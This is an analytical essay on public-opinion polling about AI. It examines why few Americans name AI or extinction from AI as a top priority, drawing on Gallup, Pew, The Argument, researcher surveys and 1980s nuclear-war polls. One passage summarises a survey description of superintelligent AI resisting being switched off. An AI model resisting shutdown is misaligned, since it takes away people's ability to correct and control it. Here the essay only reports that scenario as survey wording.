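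The words "this country" and "today" in Gallup's question make AI an even less natural answer. Extinction would affect every country, and most people who consider it possible don't expect it this year. A respondent who takes the wording literally might therefore leave AI out. Survey experiments about climate change have varied both parts of the wording to test their effect.

The phrase "this country" in the question is probably less of an obstacle to naming AI than it seems. In February 2026, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East as the most important problem. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of that month, and the figure rose to 5% in March and 8% in April. People named events abroad once their own country was involved and the fighting was under way. The word "today" may be a bigger obstacle to naming AI.

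### What other open-ended questions find

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in July 2026 which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. This question is a useful comparison because it leaves out both "problem" and "today". A person who thinks AI is doing no harm now could still answer "AI" because she expects it to matter later.

Pew asked 1,793 adults the question, and 2% of them, or about 36 people after weighting, gave an answer that fit its "Tech/AI" category. In Gallup's poll the same month, the weighted count for its technology category was about three out of 1,200. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

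The change of wording may be one reason for Pew's higher figure, which would support Wlezien's argument. But the environment, another issue with long-term global risks, stood at 1% in both polls, so the new wording didn't raise the figure for every issue of this kind. Most of Pew's respondents answered online, which may also have raised the figure for AI because they could take their time and didn't have to explain themselves to an interviewer. However, Pew asked for only one issue, which should have made mentions of AI less common than in a survey that allowed several.

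When Pew asked people to name an issue themselves, 27% gave no answer or said they didn't know, compared with 2% in the random half of the sample that got a list of issues. Thinking of an issue unaided is evidently hard, or at least takes more effort than many people want to make. Among those who named an issue, nearly 3% named AI or technology.

AI and technology tied with crime and with social issues at 2%, slightly ahead of jobs, education and the environment at 1% each. When Pew asked a similar question in 2018, it listed about 30 subjects in the results, some at only 1%, and technology wasn't among them. The 2018 poll was by telephone and covered only registered voters, so the two lists aren't strictly comparable, but the separate category for AI and technology suggests that more people now name the subject.

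Pew's main write-up, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), omits the AI figure because it charts only the answers that at least 4% of registered voters gave. The same survey also asked people which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% agreed with neither party, compared with 33% on the budget deficit, the next highest. Voters who agree with neither party on AI may want to hear more about it from candidates, or they may not think of it as an election issue.

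Napolitan News Service polls 2,000 registered voters at a time and sorts their answers into categories with an AI tool built on Google's Gemini. In June 2026, 34% named the economy, 15% named foreign policy, Iran or war, and 12% named politics, according to its *In Their Own Words* (2026). The public summary gives no figure for AI, so it is a less precise guide to how often people name it.

A longer summary from October 2025 leaves little room for AI. Napolitan News Service (2025) listed seven subjects, from the economy at 30% to climate at 2%, which together accounted for 94% of voters. If each voter counted towards only one subject, all other subjects, including AI, shared the remaining 6%. Three weeks earlier, a summary from Napolitan News Service (2025) had described the question as being about the most important *political* issue "right now". A voter who took that description literally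 could have left out AI because it is a technology rather than a political issue, or because its worst dangers lie in the future.

There is more data from outside the United States, but it includes no figure for AI. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Politics came first in only nine countries, including the United States, and only Taiwan had a significantly higher share of people naming it than the United States did. The usual American results, in which the government ranks far ahead of every other problem, are therefore a poor guide to which problems AI competes with elsewhere.

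Gallup concluded from the study that people's daily experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more strongly than external indicators alone. This would make people in any country less likely to name extinction from AI, because nobody has experienced it. But the study has no category for technology, so it can't show whether AI is as rare an answer in South Korea or Kenya as in the United States. Even 0.3% of the roughly 107,000 people interviewed would be about 320 people, enough for a rough comparison between regions if Gallup counted AI answers separately.

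## What happens to AI when pollsters supply a list of issues

A problem that hardly anyone mentions can become a popular answer once a pollster puts it on a list. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this with the "most important problem" question in a 1987 paper in *Science*, *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*.

In a sample of Americans, 171 people were randomly assigned to hear the question in its usual open-ended form. The other 178 heard the same question followed by four problems that Americans seldom named, and the interviewers told them they could name a different problem if they preferred.

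| Problem | Named it without a list | Chose it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1.2% | 32.0% |
| Pollution | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Legalised abortion | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| The energy shortage | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| All four together | 2.4% | 60.0% |

The groups were small, but a difference of nearly 58 points is too large to be due to chance. People given the list could still answer "unemployment" or "crime", but only 39.3% named a problem that wasn't on it.

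One reason people choose from the list is that they carry ordinary social and conversational norms into interviews, as Schaeffer and Presser point out in a review of research on survey questions. Similarly, most diners who hear a waiter list four dishes will order one of them, even if the waiter adds that the kitchen can make something else. Another reason, in line with Zaller and Feldman's theory, is accessibility. The four problems come to mind easily because the interviewer has just read them out.

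Answers chosen from a list can still be sincere. A mother may believe that bad schools are the country's worst problem but not think of them when a pollster calls. Schuman and Scott also asked for the most important national or world event or change of the past 50 years. Only 1.4% named the invention of the computer unaided, but 29.9% chose it from a list, more than chose the Second World War. Many people probably heard "event", thought of wars and assassinations, and never considered an invention.

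Including AI on a list could likewise lead more people to choose it, but the competition is usually harder. The four problems in the experiment weren't listed with inflation or unemployment, whereas AI nearly always appears on a list with the economy.

### Ratings have no limit

In October 2026, shortly before the congressional midterms, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI was very important to 44% of them, compared with 84% for the economy. It ranked eleventh, between gun policy at 45% and environment and climate policy at 41%. Three months earlier, when Pew asked adults to name an issue themselves, only 2% gave an answer about AI or technology.

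Voters could give the top importance rating to as many issues as they liked. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter gave the top rating to about eight. These ratings don't show how a voter who gave AI the top rating would rank it against the other issues she rated as highly.

Other issues also score much lower when people have to name them without a list, as in the April comparison of Pew and Gallup. Health care scored 68% in the October ratings, but only 5% of registered voters named it in Pew Research Center's July survey.

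Among people who backed Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. Part of this 20-point gap probably has nothing to do with AI, because Democratic supporters called more issues very important on average (9.4, compared with 7.3 for Republican supporters). If Republican supporters had called as many issues very important, and AI's rating had risen in proportion, about 43% of them would have called AI very important, removing roughly half the gap. This estimate is rough because the list included investigations into Donald Trump, which Democrats had a special reason to rate highly.

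Gallup's midterm ratings also showed Democrats placing greater importance than Republicans on most issues, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), which reported that the economy, health care and the war in Iran led the list. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone between 1 and 19 October. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 50% called the economy extremely important to their vote, and the same share said so of health care. Climate change came last of the 11 issues at 29%. Data-centre construction was at 30%, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

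Gallup's scores are lower than Pew's largely because Gallup offers a stronger top answer, "extremely important", above "very important". For the war in Iran, 47% chose "extremely" and another 30% chose "very", which add up to 77%. Comparing each score with the economy's in the same survey is more informative than comparing Gallup's 30% for data centres with Pew's 44% for AI. Data centres scored three-fifths as high as the economy in Gallup's survey, and AI scored just over half as high in Pew's.

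A question can also sound like a ranking when it lets people call several issues "among the most important". In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. On average, people gave that answer for more than three of these five issues.

The highest figures come from questions about AI alone. In September, 91% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI guardrails were important. Few people have a reason to call guardrails unimportant, and respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, as with the CAIS statement.

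### Choosing one issue over another

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for regulation of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others.

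The paper describes these respondents as "unprompted", but it also says they ranked AI alongside other issues. Unlike Gallup's respondents, they were therefore given AI as an option, and they still ranked it low.

In the same survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

Trippenbach and colleagues give two reasons why ratings separate issues poorly. One is what they call "top-box inflation", where many people give almost every issue the top rating. The other is that some people rate more generously than others. Neither affects a forced choice, because everyone has the same number of first places to give.

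Forced choices show the order of people's concerns but not how much more one matters to them than another. Someone who ranks AI fifth may consider it almost as serious as her first choice, or she may hardly care about it. Overlapping options also make the order harder to interpret. A translator who fears that software will replace him could rank unemployment first and AI sixth, even though both answers reflect the same worry.

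### Lists that leave AI out

AI can't score above zero if the pollster doesn't list it or accept other answers. In February 2026, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,061 likely midterm voters which issue would matter most to their vote. The choices, listed in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), were the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) shows that the economy led with 48% and energy policy came last with 1%.

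A voter who cared most about AI had to choose another issue, such as the economy or national security. The results would look the same whether there were no such voters or dozens.

Even when people can choose several issues, they can't choose AI if it isn't listed. Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 72% considered inflation when voting and 24% considered student loans. AI was not an option. The 8% who chose "none of the above" might include people who cared only about AI, but anyone who cared about both AI and inflation would be counted only under inflation.

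YouGov's weekly poll for The Economist also asks Americans to choose their most important issue from a list. In early 2025 that list had 15 issues, from inflation to civil liberties, but AI wasn't one of them. A missing figure for AI in the series may therefore reflect the options offered rather than indifference. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked separately in November whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. Those questions measure opinions about AI, but not how it ranks against other issues.

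### What voters said in November 2026

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the network's midterm exit polls. But when a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling company, asked what drove people's votes, AI was the least popular answer, at 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) takes that figure from remarks by Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, at a Newsweek event.

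The format of the questions can explain much of the difference. A voter can name many issues as major factors, and CBS News noted that data centres weren't the most important one. Cygnal's figure appears to count only the issue that mattered most. The polls also covered different subjects, with CBS News asking about data centres and Cygnal about AI.

Pew's ratings give a rough sense of how low Cygnal's 1% is. If every voter had picked one issue at random from those they called very important, AI would have received about 5% of the choices (44 out of 823). Cygnal's figure was much lower, though its list of options may have been different. Voters who considered AI very important apparently tended to consider another issue more important.

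AI ranked higher when Cygnal compared it with other industries instead of other reasons for voting. Mills reports that when people were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. AI can rank near the top of a list of unpopular industries but at the bottom of a list of reasons for voting because only the second list includes inflation.

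The largest survey of the election adds little on AI. The Associated Press interviewed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *Δημοσκόπηση AP*, from the Greek news site Newsbeast, reports that about four in ten considered the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, with crime, health care and immigration further down. Its summary doesn't mention AI. That could be because few voters chose AI, but it could also be because AI wasn't an option, in which case the poll isn't evidence of how much priority voters give it.

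AI was also absent from the leading issues a year earlier in Virginia, where data centres were already common. About half of Virginia voters named the economy as the state's most important issue and two in ten named health care, according to the Associated Press's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025). Education, immigration and crime followed.

Local ballot measures are better evidence that people mean what they say about data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 such contests in November 2026. One measure in Ohio banned building data centres outright, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

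A ballot measure resembles a closed survey question in that it names the subject, and people can vote against a data centre without deciding whether it matters more than health care. Unlike a survey answer, the vote has consequences. In polling earlier in the year, CBS News found that more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, so some voters probably knew they were giving up revenue. The places that held these votes may have been unusually hostile to data centres, since a dispute often comes before a ballot measure. Still, the results show that people can act on a view about an issue that almost none of them would name as the main reason for their vote.

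### One label for several worries

Some pollsters list AI as a whole, while others list data centres or combine the two, so the polls don't all measure the same issue. In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, and AI and data centres were a single option.

| What the pollster listed | Pollster | What people did | Result |
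|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | CBS News | Said it was a major factor in their vote | Over half |
| Artificial intelligence | Pew Research Center | Rated it very important to their vote | 44% |
| Artificial intelligence | AP-NORC | Placed it among the most important issues | 35% |
| Data-centre construction | Gallup | Rated it extremely important to their vote | 30% |
| Artificial intelligence/data centres | Punchbowl News | Congressional staff put it in voters' top three | 6% |
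| AI | Cygnal | Said it drove their vote | 1% |

Emerson College used another label, "AI regulation", in a September poll, where it ranked just after immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. That seems higher than AI's eleventh place in Pew's survey, but voters can want more regulation for reasons other than extinction, such as jobs, national security or electricity bills.

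None of these labels mentions extinction. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone and someone who objects to data center noise would both count towards Pew's 44% if they called AI very important.

People's reasons for opposing data centres suggest that local complaints are common. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults by the researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, which could include fear of extinction as well as many other worries.

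*One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

The party differences also suggest that ratings of AI reflect more than fear of extinction. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI as a probable cause of extinction in YouGov's August 2025 survey, but Democratic supporters were more likely to call AI important in Pew Research Center's 2026 ratings. Pew also found that 75% of Democratic supporters dislike leaders who back data centres nearby, compared with 44% of Republican supporters. This evidence is only suggestive, because opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys.

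Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, told the Newsweek event that the voters he heard from weren't angry about one particular thing AI was doing. Mills reports that they felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control.

An experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues comes closest to ranking extinction against other worries about AI. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, alongside varying sets of other messages.

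Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The experiment measured which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition, and people may take a danger seriously without finding a message about it compelling. The three messages on extinction are also a small sample of what campaigners could say about it, and one unpopular message can lower a theme's score, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

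A split-ballot experiment could measure more directly how high a priority people give the risk of extinction from AI. A pollster would give everyone the same list of national issues except for one item, which would read "artificial intelligence" for half the sample and "the risk that AI causes human extinction" for the other half. The difference between the two items' scores would show how much of AI's rated importance depends on the broader label.

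## Why people who accept the risk do not name it as a priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that asked the same people about extinction from AI and about their top issues. Separate polls can't show whether the people who accept the danger are the same people who leave AI off their list of priorities. The online magazine surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI and 6% put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

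### Two answers from the same voters

Those three percentages are enough to work out the rest of this table by subtraction.

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two issues | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Don't call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of voters would give both (27% of 6%), which is close to the 2% in the table.

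Because the published percentages are rounded, the true overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. At 1%, voters who expect extinction would be less likely than others to prioritise AI (about 4% compared with 7%). At 3%, they would be more than twice as likely to (about 11% compared with 4%). Even if the overlap is exactly 2%, or about 60 people, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The poll therefore can't rule out a real link between expecting extinction and prioritising AI, but even with the largest overlap, nearly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

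The overlap between voters who called extinction likely and those who prioritised AI is more informative than the 25% in the headline. Only 6% of all voters prioritised AI, so at least 21% had to call extinction likely without prioritising it, however closely the two answers were related. "Don't care" is also too strong. Each voter could name only two top issues, so someone who would have ranked AI third counts the same as someone who never thinks about it.

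Most of the voters who did prioritise AI apparently had something other than extinction in mind, perhaps jobs, data centres or their children's schooling. Two-thirds of them (4 out of 6) didn't call extinction likely, though the true share could be closer to half because of rounding.

There are several possible reasons why the 25% don't prioritise AI, and more than one could apply to the same voter.

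### The belief may be shallow

If people answer survey questions using whichever considerations come to mind most easily, a voter can sincerely call extinction likely when a pollster brings it up and then not think about it again for a year. That belief would have little influence on her other answers, which is roughly what the table shows.

Older evidence on everyday worry fits this explanation. In June 2023, a few days after the CAIS statement made the news, Rethink Priorities found that 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI in their daily lives. The results had barely changed since April. The share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no change. The statement evidently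 didn't cause much immediate alarm, though a few days may be too short for a warning to affect everyday worry.

People don't seem to have looked into the danger much either. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement came out, though at a very low level. The Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting on AI safety in November 2023, made little difference. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and only a rough guide to what the public cares about.

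An experiment from October 2025 suggests instead that opinions about AI risk are not shallow. *Study Report*, by Travis M., says the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Half read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and half also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, the longer description explained why such a system might resist being switched off and ended with the possible death of all life on earth. If opinions were shallow, reading several new reasons for alarm ought to change them. Across the 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

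The participants may have had firmer views than most people, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. They may also have had one general attitude to AI rather than 16 separate opinions. People who were concerned about one problem tended to be concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. A stable unease about AI could therefore make extinction sound likely to voters who have not thought much about extinction itself.

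Interviewing the same voters again a few months later would be a better test. If most of the 27% still thought extinction likely, their answers would be hard to dismiss as guesses.

### The danger may seem distant or abstract

Lakshya Jain, director of political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a discussion of its poll results that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compared this to the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had guaranteed a right to abortion. Polls had shown beforehand that overturning Roe would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

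The pollsters' evidence comes from The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code*, which reports whether voters would ban companies from replacing workers with AI in various professions. Software engineering was the only one where more people supported a ban than opposed it, by 44% to 41%. Manufacturing was tied at 44%, and for many other professions opponents led by more than ten points. The pollsters consider software engineering and manufacturing the two industries most exposed to AI so far, so people may become more protective once they can see a threat. But the article also suggests that Americans want to protect software engineering because it had become a symbol of getting ahead without an elite education, which is unrelated to how concrete the danger is.

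People who reject the CAIS statement often say the danger is too far off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a separate 2023 survey in which 1,101 Americans explained their view of the statement in their own words. Of the 342 who disagreed with it, 21.6% mentioned that AI was not a threat yet, though Longterm Wiki's summary gives the figure as 18%. One person doubted that AI was close to ending the world when Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed since then.

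These people rejected the statement, so their answers can't directly explain why others accept the risk but rank it low. Their reasoning could still be common in both groups. Rethink Priorities noticed that many who rejected the statement inferred "we needn't worry now" from "AI can't do this now", which makes sense only if there will be time to act later. A voter who thinks extinction is likely in her grandchildren's lifetime may assume this too, and so put the cost of living first.

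Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail to move people:

- People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they encounter them, an idea known as terror management theory.
- People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, so a forecast of rapid AI progress sounds unrealistic.
- People engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect.

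The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI. Its own message test, in which existential risk came last, helps a little to tell them apart. If the main problem were that people avoid thinking about death, messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, but they scored noticeably better than those about existential risk. Messages about children ranked second, behind those about jobs, even though participants in focus groups on the subject kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide. The self-reference effect fits these results better, because nearly everyone has had a job or knows a child, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

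The subject of a message mattered more than its wording. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and tried several styles, including plain statements of risk, appeals to what other people think and short stories. Messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in every style, so better writing might not have made the extinction messages as effective.

The ratings from Clearer Thinking only partly support this explanation. Misinformation, scams and surveillance by authoritarian governments caused the most concern, and all three are already happening, while superintelligence came 13th out of 16. But low-quality AI content came 14th and romantic relationships with AI came 15th, though plenty of people have encountered at least the first. Evidently, people can see a problem without being very concerned about it. Scores in the lower part of the list were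 close together, so the exact order there is uncertain.

The belief that extinction is far off can't be the whole explanation either. In April 2023, 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. If a group of that size still exists, almost none of its members name AI when Gallup asks about the country's top problem.

### Other problems may seem more urgent

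In the reasons study, the 36% who cited other priorities mentioned climate change particularly often. Younger people were more likely than older people to cite other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%), so concern for the planet's future may draw some of them away from AI. The researchers hadn't planned the age comparison and recommended checking it in a larger survey.

The statement probably encouraged people to compare problems, because it mentions pandemics and nuclear war. Several respondents objected to putting AI on the same level as nuclear war, and one of them still considered the risks of AI worth thinking about. Rethink Priorities pointed out that such people might support action on AI even though they rejected the statement. The 36% therefore includes some people who accept the risk to a degree but rank it below other problems, the same combination that The Argument found in its poll.

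More recent polling shows that AI competes with many other concerns, including the cost of living. Gizmodo describes a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen the most. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, and only one in four felt confident about their financial future.

Competition from other issues easily explains why so few voters overall put AI in their top two. It explains less well why voters who expect extinction are barely more likely to do so than everyone else. Both groups live with the same prices and could choose the same number of issues, so fear of extinction should give AI some advantage. That advantage may exist without showing up in the poll, because a voter whose fear moved AI from her twelfth most important issue to her fifth would still give the same answer.

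A survey could test whether competition from other issues explains the gap by asking voters to rank every issue on a long list. If those who expect extinction usually placed AI just below the economy and health care, competition would be a sufficient explanation. If they placed it near the bottom, like everyone else, their belief would seem to have little effect on their priorities.

### People may fear for society more than for themselves

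Before rating any specific problems, Clearer Thinking's participants said how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society.

| | Effects on own life | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| High concern (top two answers) | 35% | 55% |
| Low concern (bottom two answers) | 36% | 21% |

Among individual participants, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. The remaining 54% were equally concerned about both.

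The gap is smaller for job losses, a more familiar danger. The New Republic reports a survey of 2,511 working-class registered voters in which 73% were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62% worried that it could affect their own job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them. So most of these voters did connect the national problem to their own lives, though some of the 62% may have been worried only about someone else's job.

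This may explain why people don't lie awake worrying about AI, but it explains their priorities less well. Gallup asks for the most important problem facing the *country*, so a person who fears for society but not for herself should, if anything, be more likely to name AI here than when asked about her own life. The explanation works only if people judge the country's problems largely by their own experience, as Gallup's international study suggests they do.

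People can also act politically on a worry that doesn't affect them personally. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call "World Guardians", who are somewhat older and better off than average. Its members considered their own jobs fairly safe, but they were almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations. They were also more likely to vote and sign petitions. People in the focus groups who worried about their own jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

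Nobody could escape extinction, whereas a person can reasonably expect most social problems, such as misinformation, to damage the country without harming her. If she calls extinction likely but doesn't fear for herself, she probably expects it after her lifetime or hasn't connected the prediction to her own future. The gap between her concern for society and her concern for herself would then result from how distant extinction seems or how shallowly she believes in it, and wouldn't be a separate reason for not naming AI as a priority.

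### People may think nothing can be done

A voter who thinks extinction is unavoidable might see no point in making it a priority. There is some evidence that people feel helpless. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people described AI and technological change as things that happen to them, and that 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, compared with 33% who thought they did.

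But most voters say they want something done, and few people would ask for measures they thought were completely useless. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). It found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards. The Argument also found support for major government programmes, such as a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, if AI caused the widespread problems people fear.

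These answers are also prompted agreement, and the first set comes from a campaigning organisation. A voter can want an off switch while doubting that any company will build one. Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, cautioned that people haven't fully thought through what a basic income would involve. The answers therefore suggest that voters don't consider action pointless, but they don't show that voters expect it to succeed.

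In the 2023 reasons study, overconfidence was easier to find than despair. Of those who rejected the statement, 8.8% thought humans would keep AI under control, often because people write the programs. One respondent admitted to not understanding AI well but couldn't see why someone wouldn't just shut the computer off. People who think extinction is likely are presumably less confident that AI could be shut off, so we can learn little from these answers about how hopeless they feel.

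A more basic problem with this explanation is that people often name problems they have little hope of solving. The government and poor leadership top Gallup's list month after month, and many of those who name them surely don't expect Washington to improve soon. For hopelessness to explain AI's low ranking, it would have to discourage people from naming AI more than it discourages them from naming the government. A pollster could test this by asking everyone who calls extinction likely whether new laws could reduce the chance. If hopelessness is the reason, those who leave AI out of their priorities should answer "no" more often than those who include it.

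### Experts who know the subject and still name something else

None of these explanations requires people to be ignorant of the danger, and a survey of AI researchers suggests they needn't be. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team from University College London emailed researchers around the world who had recently published papers. The survey, sent in June and July 2024, asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team analysed responses from 4,260 people, 3,718 of whom answered this question in their own words.

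Only 3.4% of the answers, or about 126, mentioned existential risk. The table shows the most common worries along with those closest to extinction.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
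| Humans losing control over their lives | 1.0% |

As with Gallup's figures, the result depends partly on how answers were sorted into categories. A researcher who worried about making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not share human interests was counted under "alignment and control", though she may have had a catastrophe in mind. The last five rows add up to 12%, which is an upper limit for answers in these categories connected with extinction, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some had little to do with catastrophe. For example, one "advanced AI" answer simply called artificial general intelligence the most interesting worry.

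Nearly all respondents named something other than extinction, even though this question made extinction in one way much easier to name than Gallup's did. It was already about AI, so respondents weren't choosing between extinction and problems like inflation or immigration. They also worked in the field, and 95% said their job mostly or somewhat involved AI. They had very likely heard the argument that AI could end humanity, since the CAIS statement had made headlines around the world a year earlier.

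Researchers, like the public, respond differently when asked about the risk directly. In the *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts reports that the median researcher saw at least a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. It asked three versions of the question, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and, without contradiction, worry more about misinformation, which she may think is certain to get worse.

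O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking for a probability, which they say treats researchers as if they could predict the future and leaves them little room to describe risks in their own way. AI Impacts replies that its survey had the better method, with a response rate of 15% compared with 4% for the London survey. The London team gives its own rate as 7.6%. The two figures for the London survey seem to differ because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started it, while the 4,260 in the final analysis make up about 4%. By either figure, most of those invited didn't take part, and they may have had different worries.

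Enthusiasts for AI safety don't appear to account for the 5% median. AI Impacts looked separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. But this means many researchers gave a figure for a subject they had barely considered, and their estimates may be as shallow as some of the public's.

O'Donovan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their 3%, which they see as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks and a sign that researchers tend to think of AI as a normal technology. Their other results give this some support, since 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. But because the question allowed only one worry, we can't tell from the answers how many researchers dismiss the others.

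Researchers' main worries did vary with their expectations about the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. Of those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI wasn't inevitable. The sceptics were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%). Still, about 95% of those who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about something other than existential risk or alignment.

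## The same gap in polling on nuclear war and climate change

Polls about nuclear war and climate change showed the same gap long before pollsters asked about AI. Many Americans called these dangers likely, serious or worrying when a pollster mentioned them, but few named either as the country's most important problem. These older cases can help explain the gap for AI because researchers have tested how much the question's wording contributes to it, and because enough time has passed to see whether concerned people later made the dangers a priority. Many did so for a few years with nuclear war, but few did with climate change.

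### Nuclear war in the 1980s

Nearly a year into Ronald Reagan's presidency, 63% of Americans told TIME they saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years. At the end of 1983, 52% told Gallup that the chance of a world war in the next ten years was 50% or higher, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

Far fewer people named war when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. The figures below come from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, which reprints Gallup's results from 1982 to 1997.

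| Month | Fear of war, nuclear war or international tensions | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3% | 61% |
| April 1983 | 11% | 54% |
| October 1983 | 14% | 41% |
| February 1984 | 11% | 29% |
| January 1985 | 27% | 20% |
| July 1986 | 22% | 23% |
| April 1987 | 23% | 13% |
| September 1988 | 5% | 9% |
| May 1989 | 2% | 6% |
| April 1990 | 1% | 3% |

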